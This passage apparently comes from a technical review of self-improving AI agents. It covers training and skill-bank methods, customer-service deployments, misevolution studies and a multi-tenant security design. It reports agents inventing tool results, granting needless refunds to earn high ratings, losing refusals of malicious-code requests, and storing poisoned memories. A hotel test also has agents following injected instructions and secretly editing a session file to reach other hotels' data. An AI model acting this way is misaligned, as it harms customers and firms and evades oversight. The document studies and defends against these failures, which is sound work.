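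*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes training that changes the weights of a customer-service model at Keeta, Meituan's international delivery business, so that it learns from its own failures. An outside frontier model inspects conversations and decides whether each failure came from Keeta's model or from a faulty tool, policy document or other component. If Keeta's model was at fault, the software cuts the conversation at that model's first wrong decision, and the outside model writes a repair. Keeta's model then acts as both student and teacher. The student sees the conversation up to the cut and makes its own decision. The teacher has the diagnosis and the repair added to its context. Training moves the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's, so that the model learns to decide well without seeing the diagnosis.

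### FlowEvo step by step

FlowEvo leaves the model's weights alone and builds a bank of skills, which are small programs with notes on when to use them. The bank starts empty, and the system repeats six steps for every task:

1. **Retrieve.** The software scores the stored skills by their wording, the type of task, the inputs they need and their past results, and returns up to three.
2. **Choose a route.** If a skill fits well, the agent runs it directly. If it is only related, the agent reads it while writing a new workflow. If nothing fits, the agent writes a workflow from scratch.
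3. **Execute and check.** The agent carries out the workflow, and the environment reports success or failure.
4. **Compile.** After a success, the software turns the actions into a program with blanks to fill in, such as "take {object} from {location}, go to {heating station}, heat {object}".
5. **Admit.** The software rejects duplicates, checks that the program runs as described, and blocks risky code, such as code that opens network connections. The agent may read a borderline skill but not run it.
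6. **Update and prune.** The software records the result and suppresses skills that seem to do harm.

For the last step, FlowEvo sometimes withholds a skill on purpose and compares the results:

Δ(s) = success rate with s − success rate without s

FlowEvo suppresses a skill if Δ(s), the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it, falls below −0.1 after at least five tasks with the skill and three without. In one run, a skill for moving two objects succeeded on 2 of 14 tasks, against 1 of 3 without it, so Δ(s) was −0.19. This is weak evidence, because if the skill made no difference and the three successes fell at random among the 17 tasks, at least one would land in the group of three about 46% of the time. A wrong suppression does little harm in FlowEvo, since the agent just writes a new workflow. A retailer would also have to worry that withholding a refund rule as a test means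 treating similar shoppers differently.

Ren and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move objects. They used GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model. Without a skill bank, the agent completed 33.6% of the 134 tasks. Compiling skills without reusing them raised the success rate to 38.8%, adding reuse raised it to 80.6%, and adding pruning raised it to 85.6%.

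Most of FlowEvo's gain came from repetition. ALFWorld has only six types of task, and in one run the agent used stored skills directly on 101 of the 134 tasks, succeeding on 99 of those 101. It built up its skills during the same tasks it was scored on, so the result describes learning on a stream of similar jobs, as refunds often are. Direct reuse contributed little on mathematics problems, which differ every time. FlowEvo still beat the other methods there, partly because it retries with more expensive methods when an answer fails a check, which an agent without memory could also do.

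A stricter test on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, froze the bank before scoring. Among 71 new problems that a stored skill could solve directly, running the skill solved 61, writing fresh code solved 58, and consulting written notes solved 62. The notes used 85% more tokens than the skills, so the main advantage of executable skills over notes on familiar tasks was lower token use.

### The size and cost of the gains

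| Study | Tasks | Baseline | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 134 household tasks | AFlow, a workflow search | 85.6% success, against 59.2% | 9,329 tokens per task, against 30,137 |
| Hao and colleagues | 13 test sets of 38 to 417 tasks, after learning from about 20 tasks each | ExpeL, which stores lessons from past attempts | Average score of 66.15, against 60.62 | 36% to 82% less to build than with ADAS, an automated design method |
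| *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* | 4,000 synthetic requests of ten kinds, 800 of them for learning | The same models with all 15 tools | Gains of 3.8 to 25.0 points on eight models | 33% to 46% fewer prompt tokens |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | 88,651 live conversations about product questions | LinkedIn's previous agent | 42.7% resolved without staff, against 33.7% | Hours to days for each round of improvement |
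| Jiang and colleagues | Delivery support in seven regions, over five rounds of learning | The same model before those rounds | 1.97% confirmed failures, down from 6.42% | 70.5% less per order than with GPT-5.4, the model it replaces |

The cost figures measure different things. Keeta saves money by replacing an external frontier model with a smaller one of its own, and learning contributes only by making the smaller model good enough. ReCreate's learning depends on an expensive optimiser, Claude Opus 4.5, which edits an agent that runs on the cheaper GPT-5 mini. When Hao and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for both roles, the resulting agents did not beat human-designed ones in most domains. Some of the apparent learning from experience may therefore be knowledge transferred from the stronger model into the weaker one's instructions.

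The gains also depend on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. Eight of the fifteen tools in the synthetic test of LOTS were distractors, so LOTS had plenty to prune. In a test with working tools and 112 requests, LOTS improved six of seven models, while the seventh got one fewer answer right. FlowEvo's lead over ExpeL on the household tasks was 53.2 points with the smallest version of GPT-4.1 and 21.3 with the largest. A company that already uses a strong model should probably expect smaller gains from stored skills than the headline figures.

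### Evidence from live customer service

LinkedIn randomly assigned real users to the old or new agent for two weeks. Besides the result in the table, the share of cancellations completed without staff rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. On a fixed set of 356 labelled cases, the share sent to the right human team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%. Customer satisfaction and the other measures the company monitored did not get worse.

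The two-week test is good evidence that the new system beat the old one on those measures, but weaker evidence about learning, because the new system also searched for help articles differently and had been through a different evaluation process. LinkedIn usually runs its improvement loop once a week, so the test left time for only a few rounds. A direct test of learning would compare the new agent with a copy whose prompt stayed fixed.

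The figures for product questions raise another doubt. An even random split of about 70,000 users would usually leave the groups within 500 of each other, but they differed by 1,533, so the new agent may have changed which conversations counted as product questions. Its users also opened more conversations each (1.33 against 1.20). They may have found it useful, or some may have come back because the first answer hadn't worked. The company's measure would still count that first conversation as resolved if it never reached a member of staff.

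Keeta's experiment follows one model through successive versions, so it comes closer to measuring learning. After initial training on past conversations, the model completed far more simulated cases than before, but inspection also confirmed more failures. A benchmark that counted only completed cases would not have shown the increase in failures. Over the next five rounds, the failure rate fell by more than two thirds, while accuracy in simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

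At Keeta, an outside model decides what counts as a failure and also writes the repairs used in training, so some of the fall in failures could reflect the customer-service model learning the outside model's preferences. User satisfaction, a separate check, began 4.6 percentage points below that of GPT-5.4, which served customers over the same period, and ended 1.7 points above it. Jiang and colleagues describe this as parity, which is fair for such a small lead. People also repaired faulty components and approved each release, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have developed on its own.

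### When the work changes

*Adaptive Workflow Intelligence* (Viswambaran, 2026) tested how well a system recovers from a sudden change in a simulated company that manages supplier risk. The system made 1,000 decisions and learned the outcome of each one five decisions later. Halfway through, the simulation changed which actions worked. The experiment used no language model. The system learned with a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm that estimates how well each permitted action works in the current situation, and the full design added a memory of recent outcomes.

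The full design needed an average of 4.4 decisions to recover, against 15.6 for fixed rules. But with only five runs, the margins of error were about 4 decisions for the full design and 19 for the fixed rules, so the difference may be due to chance. The plain bandit recovered in 4.2 decisions, so there is no sign that the extra memory helped. A version that stopped learning after its initial set-up appeared to recover fastest, in 1.8 decisions. Viswambaran warns against reading this as adaptation. Recovery time counts the decisions until average results return to a set fraction of their earlier level, so a policy can score well if its existing behaviour happens to suit the new conditions.

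An agent's average success rate can also fall because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent and the rules stay the same. In one FlowEvo run, the agent succeeded on 3 of 17 tasks that involved two objects and on 108 of the other 117, for an overall rate of 83%. If two-object tasks made up half the work and the success rate on each type stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 55%. Retailer A could see a similar drop after Christmas if its agent had learned mostly from cases of torn clothes and then received many disputed gift returns.

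Keeta tries to prepare for such shifts through its choice of training data. One type of case accounted for 37.8% of conversations in an early sample, so the company gave rarer types a larger share of the initial training than their share of traffic. In later rounds, it stores each failure with the policy that applied at the time and trains on several policy versions together, aiming for a model that uses the current policy instead of an old one learned in training. For example, a refund approval that was correct under a 60-day return period could be wrong after the retailer cut the period to 30 days.

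Training on new cases can also damage abilities a model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The risk depends on where the agent stores what it learns. LOTS keeps a separate list of tools for each kind of task, so adding a list leaves the others unchanged. A model's abilities all share the same weights, so training one can damage others. Before learning from repairs, Keeta's model passed 93.0% of simulated cases. When Jiang and colleagues tried to teach it a small set of repairs by preference training, which rewards a better answer over a worse one, it began handing customers straight to staff and passed only 15.1%. Training it to imitate the repairs directly also failed. The student-and-teacher method kept accuracy at 94.1%. These figures cover the job the model was being trained for, and don't measure whether five rounds of learning made it worse at rarer work.

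### Noisy and delayed feedback

Benchmarks usually report success or failure immediately and without error. To test the effect of less reliable feedback, Ren and colleagues reversed 20% of the success and failure labels that decide which skills enter FlowEvo's bank. The success rate on the household tasks fell from 85.6% to 83.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Random errors are the easier kind to survive. If a method truly succeeds with probability p and a fraction ε of the labels is reversed, the measured success rate is

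q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.2, a method that works 80% of the time appears to work 68% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time appears to work 44%. The gap narrows, but the better method still scores higher as long as ε is below one half. Ratings that favour refunds, as in Shao and colleagues' example of misevolution, err in one direction, so collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

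Automatic judges also make errors. LinkedIn's language-model judge agreed with human reviewers on 87% of a sample of 100 chats. In simulations on another set of 100 support cases, the company reports that under 0.1% of its agent's answers contained claims missing from the retrieved articles. With that much disagreement, the judge may not be reliable enough to support so precise a figure. *A/B Agent* (2026) instead relies on outcomes from live A/B tests. It proposes changes to a recommendation system, stores the test results, and uses them to choose its next proposals. This works when the relevant outcome appears during the test.

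A refund may prove wrong only months later, when an auditor finds a pattern of false claims or a supplier rejects the returned goods. If an agent settles 200 refunds a day and mistakes take 60 days to surface, it will settle 12,000 refunds under a new rule before the first mistake is found, whereas Viswambaran's learner waited for five decisions. Meanwhile, faster signals, such as ratings and the number of cases closed without staff, may look good. When the loss appears, the firm must work out which version of the agent approved the payment and which stored lesson influenced the decision. Ren and colleagues list delayed feedback among the challenges that FlowEvo has yet to face.

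## Experiments in which agents learned unsafe behaviour

An agent can become less safe as it gets better at its job. Shao and colleagues, who coined the term misevolution, tested for this in 2025. They compared how existing self-evolving systems handled harmful requests before and after learning from ordinary work. In most of the experiments, nobody tried to corrupt the agent. The learning did improve performance. A coding agent with memory went from solving 46% of 50 software problems to 60%, and automatic changes to another system's workflow raised its accuracy on short programming problems from 81.6% to 93.3%.

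### Memory and refusals

SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises its past attempts into strategies for later ones. Shao and colleagues ran it on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, for three rounds of software problems. They then put the strategies into its context window and gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. Adding the strategies reduced the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor fully succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

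The model's weights had not changed, and the strategies came from ordinary software work. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without checking whether it suits the new case. Successful software fixes only show an agent carrying on until the task is done, so they offer no example of when to decline. The prompt with the strategies also told the agent to use them to complete the current task, and that instruction may account for part of the fall.

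In a smaller experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models 30 tasks that required a tool, but disabled the tool. Qwen3-Coder-480B made up a result in 22 tasks when it had a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, and in 19 when it didn't. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 21 tasks with the memory and 18 without it. A difference of three tasks per model is too small to rule out chance.

### Refunds that earn high ratings

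Shao and colleagues also found what they call deployment-time reward hacking, in which a deployed agent repeats actions associated with high scores in the past, even when they harm the user or the company. The agent learns this behaviour from the records in its memory, without retraining.

In one experiment, researchers watched unsafe behaviour develop in a simulated customer-service desk. One copy of the model Qwen2.5-72B wrote customers' requests, another chose an action and replied, and an evaluator scored the reply. The score went into the service agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get high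 ratings.

The memory's design helps to explain why one event could matter so much. The agent's prompt listed the past success rate of each action, and a single success changes that rate most when the action has rarely been tried. If the agent had tried a refund only once and failed, one success would raise the rate from 0% to 50%. After 100 attempts, one success would hardly change it. A higher rate encourages the agent to give more refunds, and each pleased customer adds another success. A retailer that tested this agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

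The simulated ratings may not resemble real ones. The evaluator's instructions printed in the paper's appendix describe a customer who gives a high score only if a sales representative lies about a drone. But the simulated customers had faulty products or questions about shop policy, so the appendix may contain the wrong instructions. If the simulation did use them, the agent learned from an evaluator that gave honest answers lower scores.

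To compare more models, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, ten each in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case contained three successful and three failed experiences, followed by a new query. In one, a customer asks only what the exchange policy is, and the agent issues a refund because refunds had scored well. Across seven models, 71.8% of replies were unsafe on average. Without the experiences, the same models gave no unsafe replies.

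Results varied widely by model and subject. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies in 39 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and GPT-5 in 14. The last two are below the paper's figure of more than 60% for such models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors in finance, where Claude refused to advise a user on stealing from a grandmother's retirement account. But every model failed at least eight of the ten service cases. Shao and colleagues think that obvious danger triggers a model's safety training. An unnecessary refund doesn't look dangerous, so a retailer can't rely on that training to prevent it.

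### Tools that outlive their first task

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool, and the second involved a possible security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive and later use it on an archive built to reach files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of the second tasks. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check when using it.

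A flawed tool can pass its first task because that task doesn't need the missing check. In one example, an agent wrote a program that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient. The 65.5% figure doesn't measure how much reuse adds to the danger, because the results include no agent that wrote new code for the second task. Some of the failures may simply reflect how often these models write insecure code.

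Agents can also adopt other people's tools. Shao and colleagues prepared 371 versions of popular open-source projects with hidden malicious code and asked six models to turn them into tools. Qwen3-235B refused the most projects, 7.28%, while GPT-4o refused one, or 0.27%. The task instructions encouraged these low refusal rates by telling the models to work mainly from each project's description and to use the code only for reference.

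### A workflow that selects against refusal

AFlow, the workflow search, started with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. It then made 20 rounds of changes and scored them on programming problems. The best workflow had the model write three answers independently and then choose one. On the malicious-code requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

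The choosing step favoured detailed, complete answers. In one example it passed over a program that merely printed a message and picked one that really contacted an attacker's server. A simple calculation shows how much such a preference can matter. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability p, and the workflow refuses only if all three attempts do. Then

P(workflow refuses) = p³

With p = 0.363, the result is 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a workflow can lose most of its refusals even if no single attempt becomes less safe. A refund agent that drafted three decisions and kept the most helpful one would have the same weakness.

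Shao and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-72B a memory instead of a new workflow. They concluded that the workflow did more damage, but that depends on the measure. The workflow raised the attack success rate more (by 28.7 percentage points, against 21.9 for memory), while memory lowered the refusal rate slightly more (by 34.4 points, against 30.7 for the workflow).

### Training that erodes safety

To study changes to the model itself, Shao and colleagues tested four versions of Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own coding problems. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. In the two versions built on coding models, the refusal rate for malicious-code requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. Measurements every ten steps showed a gradual decline over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change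 in the service simulation.

SEAgent, which operates a computer and generates harder tasks as it improves, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after training, up from 39.5%. It no longer tended to refuse harmful instructions, and it began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. However, it became safer in cases involving the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors.

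Absolute-Zero's training problems were ordinary coding tasks with no harmful content. To look for another cause of the drop in safety, Shao and colleagues ran a test they describe as preliminary, in which they trained one model directly on the correct solutions instead of rewarding it for solving problems. The model gave safe answers to 52.25% of HarmBench requests, compared with 63.5% under the original method and 70.5% before any training. The researchers suggest that the main cause is the pressure to perform well. An objective that scores only coding does nothing to preserve refusals.

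### What the fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for most of the problems they found.

| Component | Measure | Before learning | After learning | Fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Malicious-code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Tell the agent that memories are references and not rules | 66.9% |
| Memory | Unsafe replies in the 40 written cases | 0% | 71.8% | The same instruction | 51.4% |
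| Tools written by the agent | Unsafe second tasks | Not measured | 65.5% | Scan new tools and check them again at reuse | Not tested |
| Tools from outside | Malicious projects refused by Qwen3-235B | No earlier level | 7.28% | Tell the agent to assess safety first | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Malicious-code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Tell the choosing step to avoid unsafe answers | 13.1% |
| Model | Safe answers from the smallest Absolute-Zero model | 64.0% | 59.5% | Train further on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour | 62.75% |

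The fixes did not fully restore the starting level in any experiment that had one for comparison. After extra safety training, the model was five answers short of its original score on 400 requests, a gap that could be due to chance. The instruction about memories recovered only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost, though it didn't reduce the agent's success on software problems. The workflow fix recovered even less, and a person had to find the weak step after the search had created it.

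In the written cases, the researchers chose which past actions had succeeded. The cases therefore show how a model responds to a misleading memory, but not how often ordinary use produces one. Only the service simulation addressed how often this happens, and it used one model and ten test queries at a time.

Language models also judged most of the results, but errors in judging are unlikely to explain the large effects. In the written cases, the judge's counts differed from a human's by at most two of 40 for any model. For the tools that agents wrote, human and model judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for one model and 0.82 for another (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A bigger limitation is that newer versions have replaced most of the models tested. Some of the trained models were also small and refused only a third of malicious-code requests to begin with.

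### Later studies

An independent group reported a similar decline in safety in April 2026. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories taken only from harmless web and household tasks. They measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests on three benchmarks. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons. On one web benchmark it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate didn't return to its starting level in runs of more than 800 steps.

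Memories make a prompt longer, which can affect a model's behaviour regardless of what they contain. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the memories with extra general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, close to its original 37%, so the content of the memories caused most of the rise. Retrieving more memories at once raised the rate further.

The researchers also read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Usually the memory had supplied a general procedure, or an action that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents had previously failed at the harmful task for a technical reason, and experience made them competent enough to complete it.

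When Zhao and colleagues added memories of harmful requests that the agent had refused, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent also began refusing harmless tasks. A refund agent with many refusals in its memory might likewise reject valid claims.

The most recent evidence comes from *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which tested three 2026 models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each ran as a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The agent could change its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools while doing ordinary tasks. The researchers then stopped it from changing further and compared it with a copy that had not evolved. Task completion rose from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none.

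The zero results from the method, because an automated search kept rewriting the tests to find ones that the evolved agent failed and the unchanged copy passed. Counting every test version the search tried gives a less one-sided comparison, in which evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). In 242 cases only the unchanged agent failed, so evolution sometimes made behaviour safer. The full count is still biased, because the search was designed to find failures caused by evolution. It supports the claim that the problem persists in current models, but it cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is in normal use.

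In the 720 tests, agents failed most often after changes to tools (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, a tool had hidden sensitive details by default, and an agent rewrote it to hide them only on request. Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of danger. On Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from memory or standing instructions but only 54.8% of those from tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code it runs.

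### Deliberate corruption of memory

An attacker can also feed an agent false experience, which is known as memory poisoning. An ordinary prompt injection normally ends with the conversation because it lasts only while it is in the context window. But if the agent stores the injected instruction, or a lesson based on it, the software can retrieve it in later conversations with other people. In terms of θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), the attacker controls part of one trajectory τ, and the update function f carries its effect into every later version of the agent.

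Storing an instruction in memory can also hide where it came from. Suppose a dishonest shopper claims that the retailer always refunds a certain product without a return, and the refund agent saves the claim in memory as a rule. When it serves the next shopper, the agent reads the rule as its own experience. A filter that checks only the new shopper's messages would miss the attack, because those messages contain nothing suspicious. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, found that existing defences against prompt injection do not fully cover them.

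Reported success rates are high, but the test conditions often favour the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which attackers planted false records more than 95% of the time and achieved their aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but notes that those tests largely used idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises many studies for giving the attacker direct access to the memory or to a user's account. It examines poisoning through material that the agent's own tools bring in, which requires neither kind of access. This route is more relevant for a retailer, because a refund agent reads emails and claim forms from strangers.

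In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how an unsafe task can lead to later harm. In their main example, a user asks a coding agent to create an automation that sends configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as standard practice. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up, and the agent sends that person's files too. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. After each task they erased everything except the agent's saved skills, so any lasting effect had to come through those skills.

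Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 they repeated the harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. The harm did not recur in the other six, so saving an unsafe skill does not always lead to its use. The test was severe, because malicious tasks made up half of what each agent learned from. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results are better evidence of differences between agent software than between models. Chen and colleagues list a related attack, EVOMAL, in which the effects of a saved skill extend to later copies of it. That would matter to a provider that distributes successful skills to many agents.

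Checking what an agent writes to memory is a common defence, but it has limits when used alone. *MemPoison* (2026) tested open and closed models with several memory systems and found that these checks become much less effective when an attack does more than directly corrupt a record. Content filters have a similar problem, because a false record can contain plausible reasoning and look harmless by itself.

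Mao and colleagues had more success by checking skills when the agent saved them and again when it retrieved them. In their system, SafeEvolve, one model looks for unsafe steps in a new skill and another deletes or narrows them without adding text. At retrieval, SafeEvolve ranks skills by usefulness and risk, and it retires any that have contributed to enough harm. In tests on one agent, OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but SafeEvolve also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A second version, which tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, kept performance in the new session within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent and still cut harm by 16 points.

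Cautious updating can make an agent miss improvements even when nobody is attacking it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards on an agent's updates cut the share of harmful changes it accepted from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of improvements it missed from zero to 16.5%. The test used to select updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. The safeguards made the agent reject more changes without making it better at telling good changes from bad ones.

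## Why the boundary between customers should not depend on the model

A service can check every request correctly and still give an agent records unrelated to its current task. This can happen when one login covers several customers and a language model chooses among them. Baig and colleagues argue that providers should take that choice away from the model and enforce the boundary with credentials and databases, which injected text cannot change. Their argument builds on a much older problem with ordinary programs.

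### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

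The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

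A language model with access to many customers' records is also a deputy. Baig and colleagues call a deputy stochastic if it meets three conditions:

- **Delegated authority.** It holds more authority than the current request needs and selects which part to use.
- **Non-deterministic selection.** The same input can lead to different selections, and nothing guarantees that a selection is correct.
- **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data arrive through the same channel, so anyone who can place text there can compete with the user's instructions.

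Fixes for an ordinary confused deputy assume that programmers can make the program track whose authority it is using. Channel confusion makes that assumption unreliable for a language model, however much the model is tested.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user typed as data. He points out that language models have no equivalent and calls them "inherently confusable". He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

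### One injection, forty hotels

Suppose a company runs 40 hotels on a shared booking service that treats each hotel as a tenant. A regional manager's credential covers all 40. She asks the agent to summarise tonight's arrivals at hotel 7, and the agent calls a reservations tool with the argument "hotel 7". In a booking note, one guest has written an instruction to fetch hotel 23's guest list as well. If the model follows it, it calls the tool again with "hotel 23". The server checks whether hotel 23 is in the manager's entitlement E(p), finds that it is, and returns the list.

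Nothing in this sequence is a software fault. The manager is entitled to hotel 23, and the server verified that. But the agent can repeat the call for every other hotel, so one successful injection can reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p)

or every row belonging to any tenant in the entitlement. If each hotel holds 2,000 guest records, the task needed at most 2,000 and the injection puts 80,000 within reach. With a receptionist's credential, which covers only hotel 7, the same injection would reach nothing at the other 39 hotels. To profit from the records, the attacker would still need a way to get them out, such as an agent that can send email.

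### Five design rules

Baig and colleagues propose five rules, which they applied to a commercial hotel-management system.

First, no tool may have an argument that selects a tenant. The reservations tool takes a booking status, a start date and a maximum number of results, but not a hotel. An injected note may lead the model to try to look up hotel 23's guests, but no valid tool call can specify that hotel.

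The hotel must then come from another source, so the second rule is to take the scope from a signed credential. A login service lists the permitted hotels in a token and signs it with a private key. The server verifies the signature, and a gateway removes any other claim of identity from the request. The server must also read the token correctly. An early version of the researchers' software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to the same numbers as ordinary digits. Two groups that looked different to an administrator could have given access to the same hotel.

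The third rule puts the tenant filter below the tools. If each of 30 tools has to filter 50 tables itself, programmers have 1,500 places to forget a filter, and forgetting one leaks data without an error message. The researchers describe two ways to follow the rule. The stronger one gives the tools a database account that can read only filtered views of the tables, so a query to an original table fails. The weaker one sends all queries through a single software module that adds the filter. Code that tries to send the module an unfiltered query crashes, but the database account can still read every row. The hotel system uses the weaker version in production, and the researchers had tried the stronger one only on a local copy.

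A filter on one table does not protect another table that a query joins to it, so the fourth rule filters every table in the query. For example, a reservation at hotel 7 may link to a guest record that hotel 23 created during an earlier stay. In the hotel system, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. For the worst link, 15.72% of rows crossed, and every such record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

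The fifth rule limits the personal data in the output. All results pass through one function that masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year. Nobody can switch this function off. Guest names remain visible because reception staff need them. In a random sample of 500 records, no full telephone number or email address got through.

These rules guarantee less than the example of the 40 hotels might suggest. For any sequence of tool calls σ, the formal goal is

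Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p)

The right-hand side is the same set as Reachable(p), so a tenant argument that the server checks correctly already meets this goal. If a manager's credential covers 40 hotels, the rules prevent leaks through forgotten filters, joins and forged identities, but they do not by themselves keep the session to hotel 7. The design even gives some choice back to the model, because the agent can use a separate tool to select which of several permitted hotels a task concerns.

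Baig and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A provider could close it by having the manager choose hotel 7 on an ordinary screen, then issuing the agent a temporary credential for that hotel alone. E(p) would then contain only hotel 7, and an injection could reach no other hotel.

### The 373-trial test

To measure the effect of the tenant argument, the researchers gave agents hotel tasks and tested three versions of the tool. Each agent worked at one hotel but had a credential that covered three hotels. The first version had a hotel argument, which the server checked against the credential. The second had no hotel argument and took the hotel from the session. The third restored the argument and added a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data.

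In some trials, the user made an ordinary business request, asking for the same figures from a second hotel as a comparison. Others contained an obvious injection, either a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest note. The researchers used the server's log to determine the results, rather than the agents' own accounts. The table omits three harmless control trials, which leaked nothing.

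| Tool design | Ordinary requests: agent tried to reach the second hotel | Ordinary requests: second hotel's data returned | Obvious injections: other hotel's data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked against the credential | 26 of 41 | 26 of 41 | 46 of 132 |
| No hotel argument | At least 24 of 56 | 12 of 56, all by forging the session's scope | 0 of 54 |
| Hotel argument and a standing instruction | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 54 |

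With the argument present, the models tried to reach the second hotel in 26 of 41 trials. Three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of their trials, while the other models tried every time. The server answered all 26 attempts, but this result is less informative because the researchers had built it to serve any hotel in the credential.

It is also debatable whether answering the ordinary request was a breach. The user was entitled to access both hotels, and a manager comparing them might consider a refusal to be the fault. The obvious injections are better evidence of harm. Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models followed none of them, but GPT-5.4-mini followed 18 of 36 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 27 of 36.

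Without the argument, no call naming another hotel succeeded. In 12 trials, however, the agent changed which hotel the session belonged to. It could do this because the test software kept the setting in an unprotected file and some agents had a shell, which let them run commands and edit files. Gemini changed the setting in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in one of 13. No agent told the user. In seven of the 12 trials, the agent edited the original file, and the researchers' first detector missed all seven because it checked only whether the file's location had changed.

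A few agents used another trial's session file, so the log attributed their actions to that trial. Many companies' logs would have the same weakness, because they identify callers by the credentials they present. An investigator who relied on such a log could blame the customer whose credential an agent had taken.

A shell makes this kind of forgery possible, but whether an agent attempts it depends on the model. To test their initial suspicion that shell access explained the forgeries, the researchers ran Claude 15 times with a shell and 15 times without. It forged nothing in either set. The real hotel service uses signed tokens instead of a file. It rejected all seven invalid requests the researchers sent, including one with a token altered to cover more hotels. They did not test end to end whether it accepted a valid token.

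The standing instruction worked as well as removing the argument, and there were no forgeries. But 33 trials without a leak are consistent with a true leak rate of up to 10%, and those trials included only Claude and the GPT-5.6 models. The study covers one system, and three of its four authors work for the company that runs it.

### The cost of filtering

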